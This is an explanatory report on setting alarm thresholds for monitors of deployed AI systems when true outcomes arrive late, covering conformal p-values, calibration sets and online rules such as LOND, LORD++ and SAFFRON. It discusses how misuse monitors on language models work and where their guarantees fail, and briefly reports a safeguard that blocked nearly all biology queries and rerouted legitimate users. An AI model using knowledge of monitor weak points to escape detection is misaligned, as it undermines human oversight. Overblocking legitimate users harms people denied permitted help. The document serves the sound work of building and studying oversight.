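# Controlling the false alarm share of deployed AI monitors when true outcomes arrive late

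## The monitoring problem and what the false discovery rate measures

Online false discovery rate control is a family of statistical methods for setting an alarm threshold, one case at a time, so that false alarms stay below a chosen share of all alarms. Statisticians developed it for long streams of hypothesis tests, but it also suits monitoring an AI system after release. Each decision or output of the system is one case. A second program, the monitor, scores each case for how suspicious it looks and raises an alarm when the score crosses the threshold. Someone then has to check the alarm, for example by reading the output, phoning a customer or pulling a patient's file. Reviewers have limited time, and they will probably stop checking alarms carefully if they keep finding nothing wrong.

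When a monitor raises an alarm, nobody knows yet whether the case is a failure, meaning one the system got wrong. The true outcome arrives days or months later, and by then the monitor has decided whether to flag thousands of other cases.

### Where the truth arrives late

Online shops that let customers pay after delivery are a clear example of late outcomes. In *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems*, Baier and Dragiev describe a payment provider whose model must predict within a few hundred milliseconds whether a customer will default. The provider finds out whether the prediction was right only when the money comes in, which can take weeks. Predictions of order returns and customer churn also can't be checked right away.

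In hospitals, the delay is often part of the outcome's definition. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. The clinician sees the predicted risk and either books a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. If a patient is readmitted on day 4, the hospital knows the outcome that day, but it needs the full 30 days to confirm that a patient was not readmitted.

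A third setting is text that language models write for medicine, finance and law. It has to be factual, but some of it is plausible and wrong. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, propose screening each output immediately and learning from the follow-up that usually comes later. For an AI-written report, the follow-up might be an expert's review, and the delay would depend on how long the report waits for the expert.

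The payment and hospital papers mostly deal with alarms that prompt someone to check the model. Baier and Dragiev compare the distribution of incoming data with that of the training data, and Feng and colleagues test whether the model's overall performance has decayed. This report concerns monitors that flag individual cases. They raise many alarms, so it makes sense to ask what share are false.

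AI developers already run case-by-case monitors on deployed language models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, the system appends a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude returns a compact verdict that includes the kind of harm, if any, and a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%. This monitor targets harmful use rather than wrong answers, but the statistics are the same.

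When harmful conversations are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false even if its false positive rate is only 1%. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, treating the stronger classifier's labels as the truth. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 78 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags are false.

### The test behind each alarm

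To see where that gap comes from, it helps to write the monitor's decision as a statistical test. Number the cases t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let θ_t be the truth about case t, with θ_t = 0 if the case is normal and θ_t = 1 if it is a failure. The null hypothesis is the default claim that the case is normal:

H_t: θ_t = 0

The monitor's evidence against this claim is a p-value, p_t, a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be small when the case looks abnormal. What makes it a p-value is a property that Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, state as follows:

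if case t is normal, then Pr(p_t ≤ u) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1

At most 5% of normal cases may have a p-value of 0.05 or less, at most 1% may have one of 0.01 or less, and so on. A raw suspicion score does not have this property. One way to get it is to rank the score among the scores of past normal cases, which gives a conformal p-value.

The monitor raises an alarm when p_t ≤ α_t, where α_t is the alarm threshold for case t. A higher threshold means more alarms.

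### Why a fixed threshold misleads

For example, an AI system might handle 1,000 cases a day and fail on 2% of them, so a typical day has 20 failures and 980 normal cases. The operator learns whether each case was a failure after 30 days. The operator wants no more than a tenth of the alarms to be false, a target written α = 0.1.

The obvious first attempt is to use the conventional threshold of 0.05 for every case. Suppose the monitor is good enough to catch 80% of failures at that setting. The daily count is then:

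- true alarms: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- false alarms: 0.05 × 980 = 49

That makes 65 alarms a day, of which 49, or 75%, are false. If each takes a reviewer 15 minutes, the team spends about 16 hours a day on alarms, including about 12 hours on false ones.

Nothing has malfunctioned here. The 5% is the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm, while the 75% is the share of alarms that come from normal cases. People confuse these two all the time, and they drift far apart when normal cases vastly outnumber failures. Write π for the share of cases that are failures and u for the fixed threshold, and assume that exactly a share u of normal cases falls below it. Then:

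share of false alarms = (1 − π) × u / [(1 − π) × u + π × (share of failures caught)]

If 20% of cases were failures, the same monitor at the same threshold would raise 160 true alarms and 40 false ones, so a fifth of its alarms would be false. If only 0.2% were failures, about 97% of its alarms would be false. Rebjock and colleagues note that anomalies typically make up less than 1% of a stream, and that with a fixed threshold the share of alarms that are false can come arbitrarily close to 1.

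The operator could pick a smaller fixed threshold. To keep false alarms to a tenth of all alarms while still catching 16 failures a day, the monitor could raise fewer than two false alarms a day, which means a threshold near 0.0018. But a lower threshold also catches fewer failures, so the threshold has to be lower still. Suppose the scores of normal cases and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, set apart so that a threshold of 0.05 catches 80% of failures. The threshold that meets the target is then about 0.0005, and the monitor catches roughly 4 of the 20 daily failures, with a false alarm about every second day. The calculation also requires knowing the failure rate and the monitor's detection rate in advance. Both can change, and an operator who learns the true outcomes a month late may know neither.

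Developers still tend to fix a threshold or a false positive rate. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compare each score with a single threshold in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the research behind the misuse detectors that Google DeepMind runs on Gemini. They choose the threshold on validation data by weighing false positives against misses, with the heaviest weight on false positives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defends budgeting by false positive rate as practical, because a deployer can set the threshold from harmless traffic alone and the rate then holds however common misuse is. Review capacity limits how large the rate can be.

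This argument is fair when reviewers' hours are the limiting factor. In the running example, a false positive rate of 5% means about 49 false alarms a day whether failures are common or rare, and a manager can staff for that. But the manager cannot tell from the rate how many of the alarms are correct. A benchmark test will not settle this either, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common misuse is, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* also points out that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does.

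### FDP, FDR, mFDR and power

The false discovery rate puts the target on the alarms themselves. Let R(t) be the number of alarms up to and including case t, and V(t) the number of those that are false. The false discovery proportion is the share of alarms so far that are false:

FDP(t) = V(t) / max(R(t), 1)

The maximum in the denominator only avoids dividing by zero before the first alarm. The FDP depends on luck, since the same monitor on another month's cases would have a different one. No method can promise a low FDP every time without hardly ever raising an alarm. The usual target is therefore its expected value, the false discovery rate:

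FDR(t) = E[FDP(t)]

The operator in the example aims for FDR(t) ≤ 0.1 at every t. In machine learning, 1 − FDP is called precision, so the target amounts to an expected precision of at least 90% once alarms have begun.

Many of the theorems in this field cover a close relative, the marginal false discovery rate, which divides one expected count by another:

mFDR(t) = E[V(t)] / E[max(R(t), 1)]

The 75% above is a figure of this kind. The FDR and the mFDR are usually close over a long run with many alarms, but they can differ greatly when the number of alarms varies widely. Suppose a monitor has quiet and busy months, equally likely. In a quiet month it raises one alarm, which is false, and in a busy month it raises 99, all true. The FDP is 1 in quiet months and 0 in busy ones, so the FDR over a month is 0.5. The mFDR is an average of 0.5 false alarms divided by an average of 50 alarms, or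 0.01. Researchers treat the mFDR as the weaker target. It is also easier to guarantee, because Lu and colleagues' proofs need stronger independence assumptions for the FDR than for the mFDR.

Power is the share of true failures that trigger an alarm, which machine learning calls recall:

power = (failures with an alarm) / (all failures)

Power was 80% at the fixed threshold of 0.05 and about 20% at 0.0005. An FDR guarantee does not guarantee any level of power. A monitor that never raises an alarm has an FDR of zero but misses everything, so the sensible goal is the highest power available within the FDR limit.

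Controlling the false alarm share is the wrong goal when one missed failure outweighs thousands of false alarms. In that case, an operator should first decide how many misses it can tolerate, then accept whatever false alarm share follows. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, though it knew this would produce many false positives. Legitimate users had their questions rerouted to a less capable model until an August update cut such rerouting by about 85%.

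The guarantee is also an average over all alarms, so it does not limit the probability that any particular alarm is false. Suppose that 80 of 100 alarms rest on overwhelming evidence and are false 1% of the time, while the other 20 barely crossed the threshold and are false 46% of the time. The overall share is 10%, which meets the target, but each of those 20 alarms is almost as likely to be false as true. Averaging over time can also hide a run of false alarms. If 50 of a monitor's first 1,000 alarms are false and the next 50 are all false, its FDP is still only 9.5%.

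### Deciding online, with late feedback

The classical methods for controlling the FDR are offline, meaning they collect all the p-values before choosing a cutoff for the whole set. A payment model that must answer within a few hundred milliseconds cannot wait for data that arrives later in the day. An online monitor decides on each case as it arrives, using a threshold α_t that depends only on what happened earlier. In the basic version described by Rebjock and colleagues, the threshold depends only on past alarm decisions. The monitor cannot withdraw an alarm on case 400, even if cases 401 to 900 look ordinary. Since the stream has no natural end, the FDR has to stay below α at every point in it.

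That basic version ignores outcomes. Lu and colleagues developed a method called GAIF that uses the outcomes of earlier cases to adjust the threshold as they arrive. How much information GAIF gets depends on which outcomes arrive and how late. Under full feedback, the operator eventually learns the outcome of every case, as a hospital does when it tracks all its discharges for 30 days. Under alarm-only feedback, which the papers call bandit feedback, the operator learns the outcomes only of cases that triggered an alarm. This is normal when experts read only the reports that the monitor flags.

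Either kind of feedback can be instant, meaning that the operator learns the truth about each case before the monitor tests the next one, or delayed. The delay d is the number of further cases the monitor tests before an outcome arrives. Under delayed full feedback, the operator knows the truth about cases 1 to t − d − 1 when the monitor tests case t. Under delayed alarm-only feedback, the operator knows the truth only about the cases in that range that raised an alarm.

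Because d counts the delay in tests, the same wait in days can give very different values of d. In the running example, 30 days at 1,000 cases a day gives a d of about 30,000. A hospital ward that discharges 10 patients a day has the same 30-day wait but a d of only 300. The operator in the running example has no outcomes for the first month. When the monitor reaches case 45,000, halfway through the second month, the operator knows the outcomes only through case 14,999. Those cases include about 300 failures, and about 600 more are among the 30,000 cases whose outcomes are still unknown.

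With alarm-only feedback at the fixed threshold of 0.05, the operator would get 65 outcomes a day instead of 1,000. That is enough to calculate what share of last month's alarms were false. The operator could not calculate the monitor's power, though, because the four failures it misses each day are among the 935 cases without an alarm, which nobody checks. Even if the operator paid experts to read 100 of those cases every day, chosen at random, they would find a missed failure only about once every two or three days.

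## Defining the test and turning the monitor's score into a p-value

Before setting a threshold, an operator has to decide whether each test covers one case or a group of cases, and whether a small p-value should raise an alarm or release an output. These choices determine which mistakes count toward the false discovery rate and how much labelled data the monitor needs.

### One case or a window of cases

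The tests so far have each covered one case. That makes sense when someone can still act on an individual failure, for example by calling a patient back or stopping a payment. An operator who mainly wants to know whether the system has got worse can test a window instead, such as a day's 1,000 cases. The null hypothesis is then a claim about a rate:

H_w: on day w, the system fails at a rate of at most 3%

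The 3% tolerance allows some variation above the usual 2%. The FDR is then the expected share of alarms that fall on days when the rate was within tolerance. Reviewers can't tell from such an alarm which cases failed, so the usual response is to investigate the system or roll back a recent update.

If experts can check outputs the same day, a binomial calculation is enough to get the p-value for a window. Suppose they read 200 randomly chosen outputs and find 12 failures. If the true failure rate were 3%, they would expect six failures, and the probability of finding 12 or more would be about 0.018. A lower true rate would make 12 or more failures less likely, so 0.018 is a valid p-value for the null hypothesis that the rate is at most 3%.

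Without such an audit, the operator has only the monitor's scores and must compare the day's scores with those of past days that were within tolerance. Each past day counts as a single calibration case, so a window test collects calibration data 1,000 times more slowly than a test of single cases. How much power the window test gains depends on how failures arrive. Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023), in *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection*, point out that detectors that sum scores over consecutive observations suit anomalies that persist, but bring no gain when each anomaly is isolated.

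### Raising alarms or releasing outputs

An alarm monitor treats each case as normal unless there is strong evidence that it isn't. The test can also be reversed to treat each output as bad unless there is strong evidence that it is good enough to release.

| | Raising alarms | Releasing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | the case is normal | the output is bad |
| A small p-value leads to | an alarm | release |
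| FDR | expected share of alarms that are false | expected share of released outputs that are bad |
| Power | share of failures that trigger an alarm | share of good outputs that the system releases |
| Calibration set | past normal cases | past bad outputs |

The direction of the test determines whom the guarantee protects. In alarm monitoring, it protects the reviewers' time but does not limit missed failures. In release monitoring, it protects the people who rely on the outputs but does not limit how many good outputs the system holds back.

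Lu and colleagues outline a release scheme for AI-written medical reports. A model writes a report on each radiology image, and the hospital has past images for which experts also wrote reports. The scheme has five steps:

1. Score each past AI report for how well it agrees with the expert's, and count it as bad if the score is at or below a chosen cutoff.
2. Use some of the past images to train a predictor that estimates this agreement score without seeing the expert's report.
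3. Keep the bad reports among the remaining images as the calibration set.
4. For each new image, compare the predicted score of the AI's report with those of the bad reports. If it beats nearly all of them, the p-value is small and the hospital releases the report.
5. When the expert's report arrives, work out the true agreement score, and add the AI's report to the calibration set if it was bad.

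Lu and colleagues call this a "potential application" and report no experiment on it. The theorem they cite for it also assumes that each expert report arrives before the next image, although their description of the problem allows for delay. Fully updating the calibration set requires an expert report on every image, so the hospital would save time on urgent cases but would not reduce the experts' work.

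There is some evidence that release tests can work on language models. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tested one on a language model's decisions, as well as on recruitment and drug data. The method uses a fixed calibration set and no later outcomes. It can later release an output it held back, but it cannot withdraw a release. The FDR stayed within the target throughout. On the recruitment data, the method found about 80% of the suitable candidates by step 200, compared with about 10% for a simple correction that splits the error budget in advance.

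A release test is pointless when failures are already rarer than the target. The running example has a failure rate of 2%, so an operator who released everything would meet a target of 10%. The test is useful for a system that often gets things wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 reports are bad and the test releases 80% of the 700 good ones. The hospital can then release about 62 of the 300 bad reports and still meet the 10% target, so the threshold can be about 0.2. Alarms for rare failures need a threshold hundreds of times lower, which makes calibration much harder.

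### Ranking a case against normal ones

A conformal p-value turns any suspicion score into a valid p-value by ranking it. Let S_t be the score of case t, with higher scores for more suspicious cases, and let the calibration set contain n past cases known to be normal. Then:

p_t = [number of calibration scores above S_t + ξ_t × (1 + number of calibration scores equal to S_t)] / (n + 1)

Here ξ_t is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each case. It breaks ties by placing the new case at random among those with the same score. Lu and colleagues use the same formula with the order reversed, because low scores are suspicious in their notation.

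In this example, nine normal cases have scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.20, 0.31, 0.31, 0.47 and 0.62. The table shows the p-values of three new cases, and the last column uses ξ_t = 0.4.

| New score | Calibration scores above | Ties | Possible p-values | With ξ_t = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.31 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.32 |

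The p-value is valid if the normal cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. A new normal case is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and the random number spreads its p-value evenly within that place. A normal case therefore has exactly a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less. This holds however the monitor computes its scores. A poor monitor still gives valid p-values, but it misses failures because their p-values are large too.

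Setting ξ_t to 1 gives the ordinary conformal p-value, which is always the top of the range. The three cases would then have p-values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

The 1 that the formula adds to both counts matters for small p-values. Krönert and colleagues study a version without it, where the p-value is the share of calibration scores above the new one. They apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the standard offline method for controlling the FDR, to the latest m p-values. With m = 100 and a target of α = 0.1, the procedure's strictest cutoff is 0.001. A normal case meets that cutoff with a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 if there are 999 calibration cases. Adding one more calibration case almost doubles the probability, to 2 in 1,001. Krönert and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing n so that n + 1 is a multiple of m/α.

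### How many normal cases a low threshold needs

An ordinary conformal p-value cannot go below 1/(n + 1), however suspicious the case is. With 999 normal cases, the smallest possible value is 0.001. In the running example, the fixed threshold that met the 10% target was a little under 0.0005. At a threshold of 0.00045, no alarm is possible unless the calibration set contains at least 2,222 normal cases. With exactly 2,222, a case must score higher than all of them to trigger an alarm.

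Random tie-breaking can produce smaller p-values, but only by chance. The most suspicious case possible gets a p-value of ξ_t/(n + 1), where ξ_t is the random number used to break ties. With 999 calibration cases and a threshold of 0.00045, that case triggers an alarm only if ξ_t is at most 0.45, which happens 45% of the time.

Coarse scores create a similar limit that more data can't remove. Suppose a monitor rates cases from 1 to 10 and gives the top rating to 3% of normal cases. A top-rated case then has an ordinary p-value near 0.03 or above for any calibration set of reasonable size. With random tie-breaking, it would trigger an alarm about 1.5% of the time at the threshold of 0.00045. An operator who wants thresholds this low needs a monitor with finely graded scores.

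The time needed to collect 2,222 normal cases depends on where the labels come from. If outcomes arrive for every case, the running example produces that many in under three days, but the operator must wait another 30 days to know which cases were normal. If an expert has to confirm each one, at 15 minutes per case, the set takes about 555 hours of work. A test of daily windows would need 2,222 days within tolerance, or about six years, to reach the same threshold by ranking.

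### A calibration set that grows

When outcomes keep arriving, the operator can add each confirmed normal case to the calibration set. Lu and colleagues prove that the p-values of normal cases are then independent of one another if the normal cases are exchangeable and the operator learns each outcome before the next test.

A time trial in which runners start one after another shows why. If their times are exchangeable, the tenth runner has a one in ten chance of being the fastest so far. The eleventh has a one in eleven chance, whether or not the tenth set a record. Knowing how each runner ranked among those who had already finished doesn't help predict how the next one will rank.

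This argument fails when outcomes arrive late. If the monitor tests case 501 before the outcome of case 500 is known, it compares both cases with the same calibration set. Any oddity in that set affects both p-values, so they are no longer independent.

Alarm-only feedback causes a different problem, because the only normal cases the operator can confirm are false alarms, which have unusually high scores. Suppose the operator starts with 2,222 normal cases and adds 50 false alarms over a few months. A new case that outscores all the original cases but none of the 50 now has an ordinary p-value of 51/2,273, or about 0.022, up from 0.00045 before the additions. As more false alarms are added, the monitor becomes steadily less likely to raise an alarm. An operator who can't confirm a random sample of normal cases should leave the set unchanged.

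Even with full and instant feedback, the result covers only the normal cases. A failure's p-value comes from ranking it against earlier normal cases, so it can still depend on their p-values. Most threshold rules react to every alarm, including alarms on failures, so this dependence affects the thresholds. Lu and colleagues could guarantee mFDR control only for "safe" versions of their rules, in which only alarms confirmed as false add to the budget. These versions have very little power.

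### A fixed calibration set

A fixed set avoids the need for timely outcomes, since the operator assembles it once and ranks every new case against it. But the p-values are not independent, because they all depend on the same set. If its normal cases happen to have unusually low scores, every new case looks more suspicious than it should.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that the correlation between the p-values of any two normal cases is exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration cases. With 2,222 calibration cases the correlation is only 0.00045, but it can matter a lot in the extremes that trigger alarms. The first normal case has a 1 in 2,223 chance of outscoring the whole calibration set. If it does, the chance that the next normal case also does is 2 in 2,224, about twice as high.

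Small correlations between p-values also add up when someone combines many of them into one. Bates and colleagues examine Fisher's combination test, a classical test of whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a test meant to give false alarms on 5% of clean batches does so on about 20%. An operator who tests weekly windows by combining 7,000 p-values, all computed from the same 2,222 normal cases, would have about the same ratio and so roughly the same false alarm rate.

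Some FDR methods tolerate this kind of dependence. Bates and colleagues prove that these p-values have a property called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, a higher p-value for one normal case never makes high p-values for the other cases less likely. The proof assumes that the normal cases are independent of each other and of the calibration set.

Under this kind of dependence, an operator can use LOND, an early online rule that Javanmard and Montanari introduced in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015). *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) gives its threshold as:

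α_t = α × γ_t × (R(t − 1) + 1)

Here R(t − 1) is the number of alarms before case t. The operator fixes the weights γ_1, γ_2, … in advance, and they are non-negative and add up to 1. The weights divide the target among all future tests, and every alarm raises the thresholds that follow. *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (2018) contains the first proof that LOND controls the FDR under PRDS.

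The more powerful rules don't have this guarantee. According to *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024), FDR control for LORD, the rule behind LORD++, has been proved only for independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the proof to some positively dependent p-values, but each p-value must still be valid given everything that happened earlier. P-values from a fixed set fail that condition, as shown by the doubled chance of a second false alarm after a first.

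LOND's guarantee is of little use for rare failures, because its thresholds soon fall below the smallest p-value the calibration set can produce. In their experiments, Lu and colleagues use weights proportional to t^(−1.6). With a target of 0.1, the threshold for the first case is about 0.044. If none of the first 17 cases triggers an alarm, the threshold for case 18 is 0.00043, which is lower than the ordinary p-value can go with 2,222 calibration cases, so no later case can trigger one either. In the running example, there is a 71% chance that the first 17 cases include no failure.

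Spreading the weights evenly over the first 30,000 cases keeps the threshold from collapsing early, but holds it at 0.0000033 until the first alarm. A p-value that low requires about 300,000 normal cases for comparison.

In a simulation, Lu and colleagues compared LOND, using a fixed set of 50 normal cases, with their own safe rules. LOND kept the FDR below 0.1, and the safe rules had more power. But the simulation provides little evidence about monitoring rare failures, because failures made up at least 10% of cases and produced data that differed sharply from normal data.

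If the operator can still use a late alarm, the online version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a better rule than LOND. It reconsiders old cases as new alarms come in. At each step, it finds the largest number k for which at least k of the cases so far have p_j ≤ k × α × γ_j, and flags those cases. It also controls the FDR under PRDS, and it flags every case that LOND would flag and sometimes more. Liu and colleagues build their release test on this procedure. They note that their p-values are not PRDS, so they had to prove FDR control separately.

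*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* gives a stricter version of LOND that allows any kind of dependence among the p-values. It divides each weight γ_t by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which makes the threshold at case 1,000 about 7.5 times lower for the same number of alarms.

### Adjusting for an unlucky calibration set

The guarantees for a fixed calibration set are averages over all the sets an operator might have drawn. An operator has only one, and if it gives a false positive rate above or below the average, that difference persists for as long as the set is in use. Bates and colleagues show that the false positive rate, meaning the share of normal cases with a p-value of at most u, follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution across calibration sets, where ℓ is (n + 1) × u rounded down.

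With 2,222 calibration cases and a threshold of 0.00045, ℓ is 1 and the rate varies very widely between calibration sets. The average rate is 0.00045, but one calibration set in 20 gives a rate of 0.00135 or more. In the earlier bell-curve example, a rate of 0.00135 makes about 18% of alarms false, instead of just under 10%. With ten times as many calibration cases, the rate typically differs from its average by about a third.

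Bates and colleagues correct for this with calibration-conditional p-values. Suppose a new case scores just above the highest calibration score. The ordinary method gives it a p-value of 1/(n + 1), but the true share of normal cases that score this high could be larger. The corrected method replaces each possible p-value with an upper bound on the corresponding true share. The operator chooses a small probability δ, and all the bounds hold at once for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets.

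Once the calibration set is fixed, each p-value depends only on its own case, so independent cases have independent p-values. For at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets, the p-values of normal cases are also valid. For those sets, any rule that needs independent p-values keeps its guarantee.

The correction raises p-values, and the smallest ones rise by the largest factor. With the version that Bates and colleagues call the Simes adjustment, the smallest possible p-value rises from 1/(n + 1) to about 2 × ln(1/δ)/n. For δ = 0.1 that is 4.61/n, so reaching a threshold of 0.00045 takes about 10,200 normal cases instead of 2,222. With 1,000 calibration cases, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The proof also requires the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable. For up to 10% of calibration sets there is no guarantee, and if every alarm were false with those sets, the FDR averaged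 over all sets could be as high as 0.19 for a target of 0.1.

For an operator with late outcomes, this looks like the most practical of the three approaches. GAIF's proof of FDR control requires the p-values of normal cases to be independent of each other and of the failures' p-values, but it allows any delay. Corrected p-values from a fixed set meet that requirement for at least 90% of sets when δ = 0.1, so for those sets GAIF keeps its guarantee even when outcomes arrive a month late. The experiments by Lu and colleagues do not include this combination. In the running example, 10,200 normal cases are less than 11 days of traffic. The set goes out of date if normal cases change.

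### Splitting the stream when outcomes are late

Lu and colleagues' own solution for late outcomes keeps the growing calibration set but divides the stream into d + 1 interleaved sub-streams. With a delay of d = 2, for example, the sub-streams are:

- cases 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on
- cases 2, 5, 8, 11 and so on
- cases 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on

The outcome of case 1 is known by the time the monitor tests case 4, so feedback within each sub-stream is effectively instant. Each sub-stream has its own calibration set and copy of the safe rule, and the proof for instant feedback applies to it.

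Combining the sub-streams is difficult because their false alarm allowances add up. The mFDR bound allows each sub-stream a number of false alarms proportional to max(R, 1), where R is its number of alarms, so a sub-stream with no alarms has the same allowance as a sub-stream with one. To compensate, each of the d + 1 sub-streams runs at a target of α/(d + 1). The expected number of false alarms across all of them is then at most α times the expected value of max(R, 1) for the whole stream, which is the mFDR guarantee.

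In theory the method works for any delay, but Lu and colleagues simulated it only for d = 5. With an overall target of 0.2, they ran each of the six sub-streams at about 0.033, and the FDR stayed below the target. It also stayed below the target when they skipped the splitting and used whatever outcomes had arrived. This second approach had higher power but has not been proven to control the FDR.

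In the running example, d is about 30,000, so there are 30,001 sub-streams and each tests one case a month. Each runs at level 0.1/30,001, or about 0.0000033. Even if a sub-stream could use its whole level on a single case, it would need about 300,000 normal cases to reach that threshold. With the bell curves used earlier, the monitor would catch about 2% of failures at that level. Each sub-stream's calibration set gains at most one case a month, so nearly all of those normal cases must be there from the start.

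Having fewer cases doesn't shorten the calibration period. The hospital ward with 10 discharges a day has a d of only 300, so each sub-stream runs at a level of about 0.00033 and needs about 3,000 normal cases, which take at least 300 days to collect. Testing daily windows instead lowers d to 30, but calibration then requires 309 days within tolerance. The number of calibration cases needed is about d/α, and d is proportional to the number of tests per day, so the time needed stays about the same. With outcomes that take 30 days and a target of 0.1, the operator needs at least 30/0.1 = 300 days of labelled history, however many cases arrive each day.

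## Setting the alarm threshold from past alarms alone

Once every case has a p-value, the operator needs a rule for choosing each new threshold. The two standard rules, LORD++ and SAFFRON, use only past p-values and alarms, so they work even if no outcome ever arrives. Both keep a budget of permitted errors, which shrinks with every test and is partly restored by every alarm.

### Alpha-investing

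The simplest method uses a fixed budget. An operator with a target of 0.1 can choose thresholds that add up to 0.1 over all future cases, which keeps the expected total number of false alarms at or below 0.1. The thresholds then shrink towards zero no matter how many failures the monitor finds.

*Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) uses a budget that can grow, called alpha-wealth. If a case tested at threshold α_j triggers no alarm, the wealth falls by α_j/(1 − α_j). If it triggers an alarm, the wealth rises by a fixed reward, which can be as large as the target α. With α = 0.1, a test at a threshold of 0.01 that triggers no alarm lowers the wealth by 0.0101, so one alarm with the largest reward offsets about ten such tests. False alarms raise the wealth by as much as true ones, because nobody knows yet which alarms are false.

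Aharoni and Rosset made the scheme more flexible in *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013). They had public scientific databases in mind, where research teams test hypotheses at different times and nobody knows how many tests will follow. Their version lets the operator separately choose the threshold, the amount deducted for the test and the reward, which is capped. When the deduction equals the threshold, the reward can be at most α.

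Both papers guarantee control of only the mFDR. Javanmard and Montanari (2017), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, proved FDR control when the p-values of normal cases are independent of one another and of the failures' p-values, and an extra past alarm never lowers a later threshold. Their proof also required the starting wealth and the reward to total at most the target, α. An operator who started with half of α could therefore earn at most half of α per alarm.

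### The LORD++ constraint

Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, showed that only the first alarm has to earn the smaller reward. Their rule, LORD++, charges each test exactly its threshold and keeps the running total below a limit:

α_1 + α_2 + … + α_t ≤ α × max(R(t), 1)

The mFDR guarantee follows in three steps:

1. Given the alarms so far, a normal case tested at α_j triggers a false alarm with probability at most α_j. The expected number of false alarms is therefore at most the expected sum of the thresholds used on normal cases.
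2. The operator doesn't know which cases are normal, so LORD++ adds up the thresholds of all cases. This can only make the total larger.
3. The constraint caps that total, so E[V(t)] ≤ α × E[max(R(t), 1)]. Dividing by the right-hand expectation gives mFDR(t) ≤ α.

The bound is harder to prove for the FDR, because a false alarm changes both the numerator and the denominator. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues prove that it still holds under Javanmard and Montanari's two conditions. Independence is the harder condition to meet in practice, especially when alarms cluster.

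To stay within the limit, LORD++ spreads each payment over later cases. Let s_0 be the starting budget, and let τ_1, τ_2 and so on be the positions of the cases that triggered the first alarm, the second alarm and so on. The threshold for case t is:

α_t = s_0 × γ_t + (α − s_0) × γ_(t−τ_1) + α × [γ_(t−τ_2) + γ_(t−τ_3) + …]

Only alarms before case t affect its threshold. The weights γ_1, γ_2, … never increase and add up to 1, so the thresholds never add up to more than the total error budget. After R alarms, that budget is s_0 + (α − s_0) + (R − 1) × α, which equals R × α. The first alarm adds only α − s_0 because max(R, 1) is 1 whether there have been no alarms or one.

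For example, take α = 0.1, s_0 = 0.05 and weights proportional to j^(−1.6), as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. The first weight is 0.437, so the first threshold is about 0.022. Suppose cases 5 and 7 trigger alarms:

| Case | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0219 | no |
| 2 | 0.0072 | no |
| 3 | 0.0038 | no |
| 4 | 0.0024 | no |
| 5 | 0.0017 | yes |
| 6 | 0.0231 | no |
| 7 | 0.0082 | yes |
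| 8 | 0.0483 | no |
| 9 | 0.0175 | no |

The thresholds add up to 0.134 after nine cases, below the limit of 0.2 for two alarms. The threshold rises after each alarm, and it rises more after the second because that alarm makes the full 0.1 available for later thresholds.

### What SAFFRON changes

LORD++ pays for every test, including tests of failures, although a failure can't cause a false alarm. Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018), in *SAFFRON*, reduce this waste by using the p-values to estimate how much of the spending went on normal cases. Their rule replaces the left side of the constraint with:

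the sum of α_j/(1 − λ) over the cases with p_j > λ

The operator chooses λ, which is 1/2 by default. At the default, a test adds nothing to the estimated number of false alarms if its p-value is 0.5 or less, and adds twice its threshold if the p-value is higher. A normal case with a uniform p-value is above 0.5 half the time, so it still adds α_j on average. A failure usually has a small p-value and adds nothing.

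SAFFRON sets its threshold using the LORD++ formula with two changes. It multiplies the result by 1 − λ, and it moves along the sequence of weights only when a p-value exceeds λ, so a run of small p-values doesn't lower the threshold.

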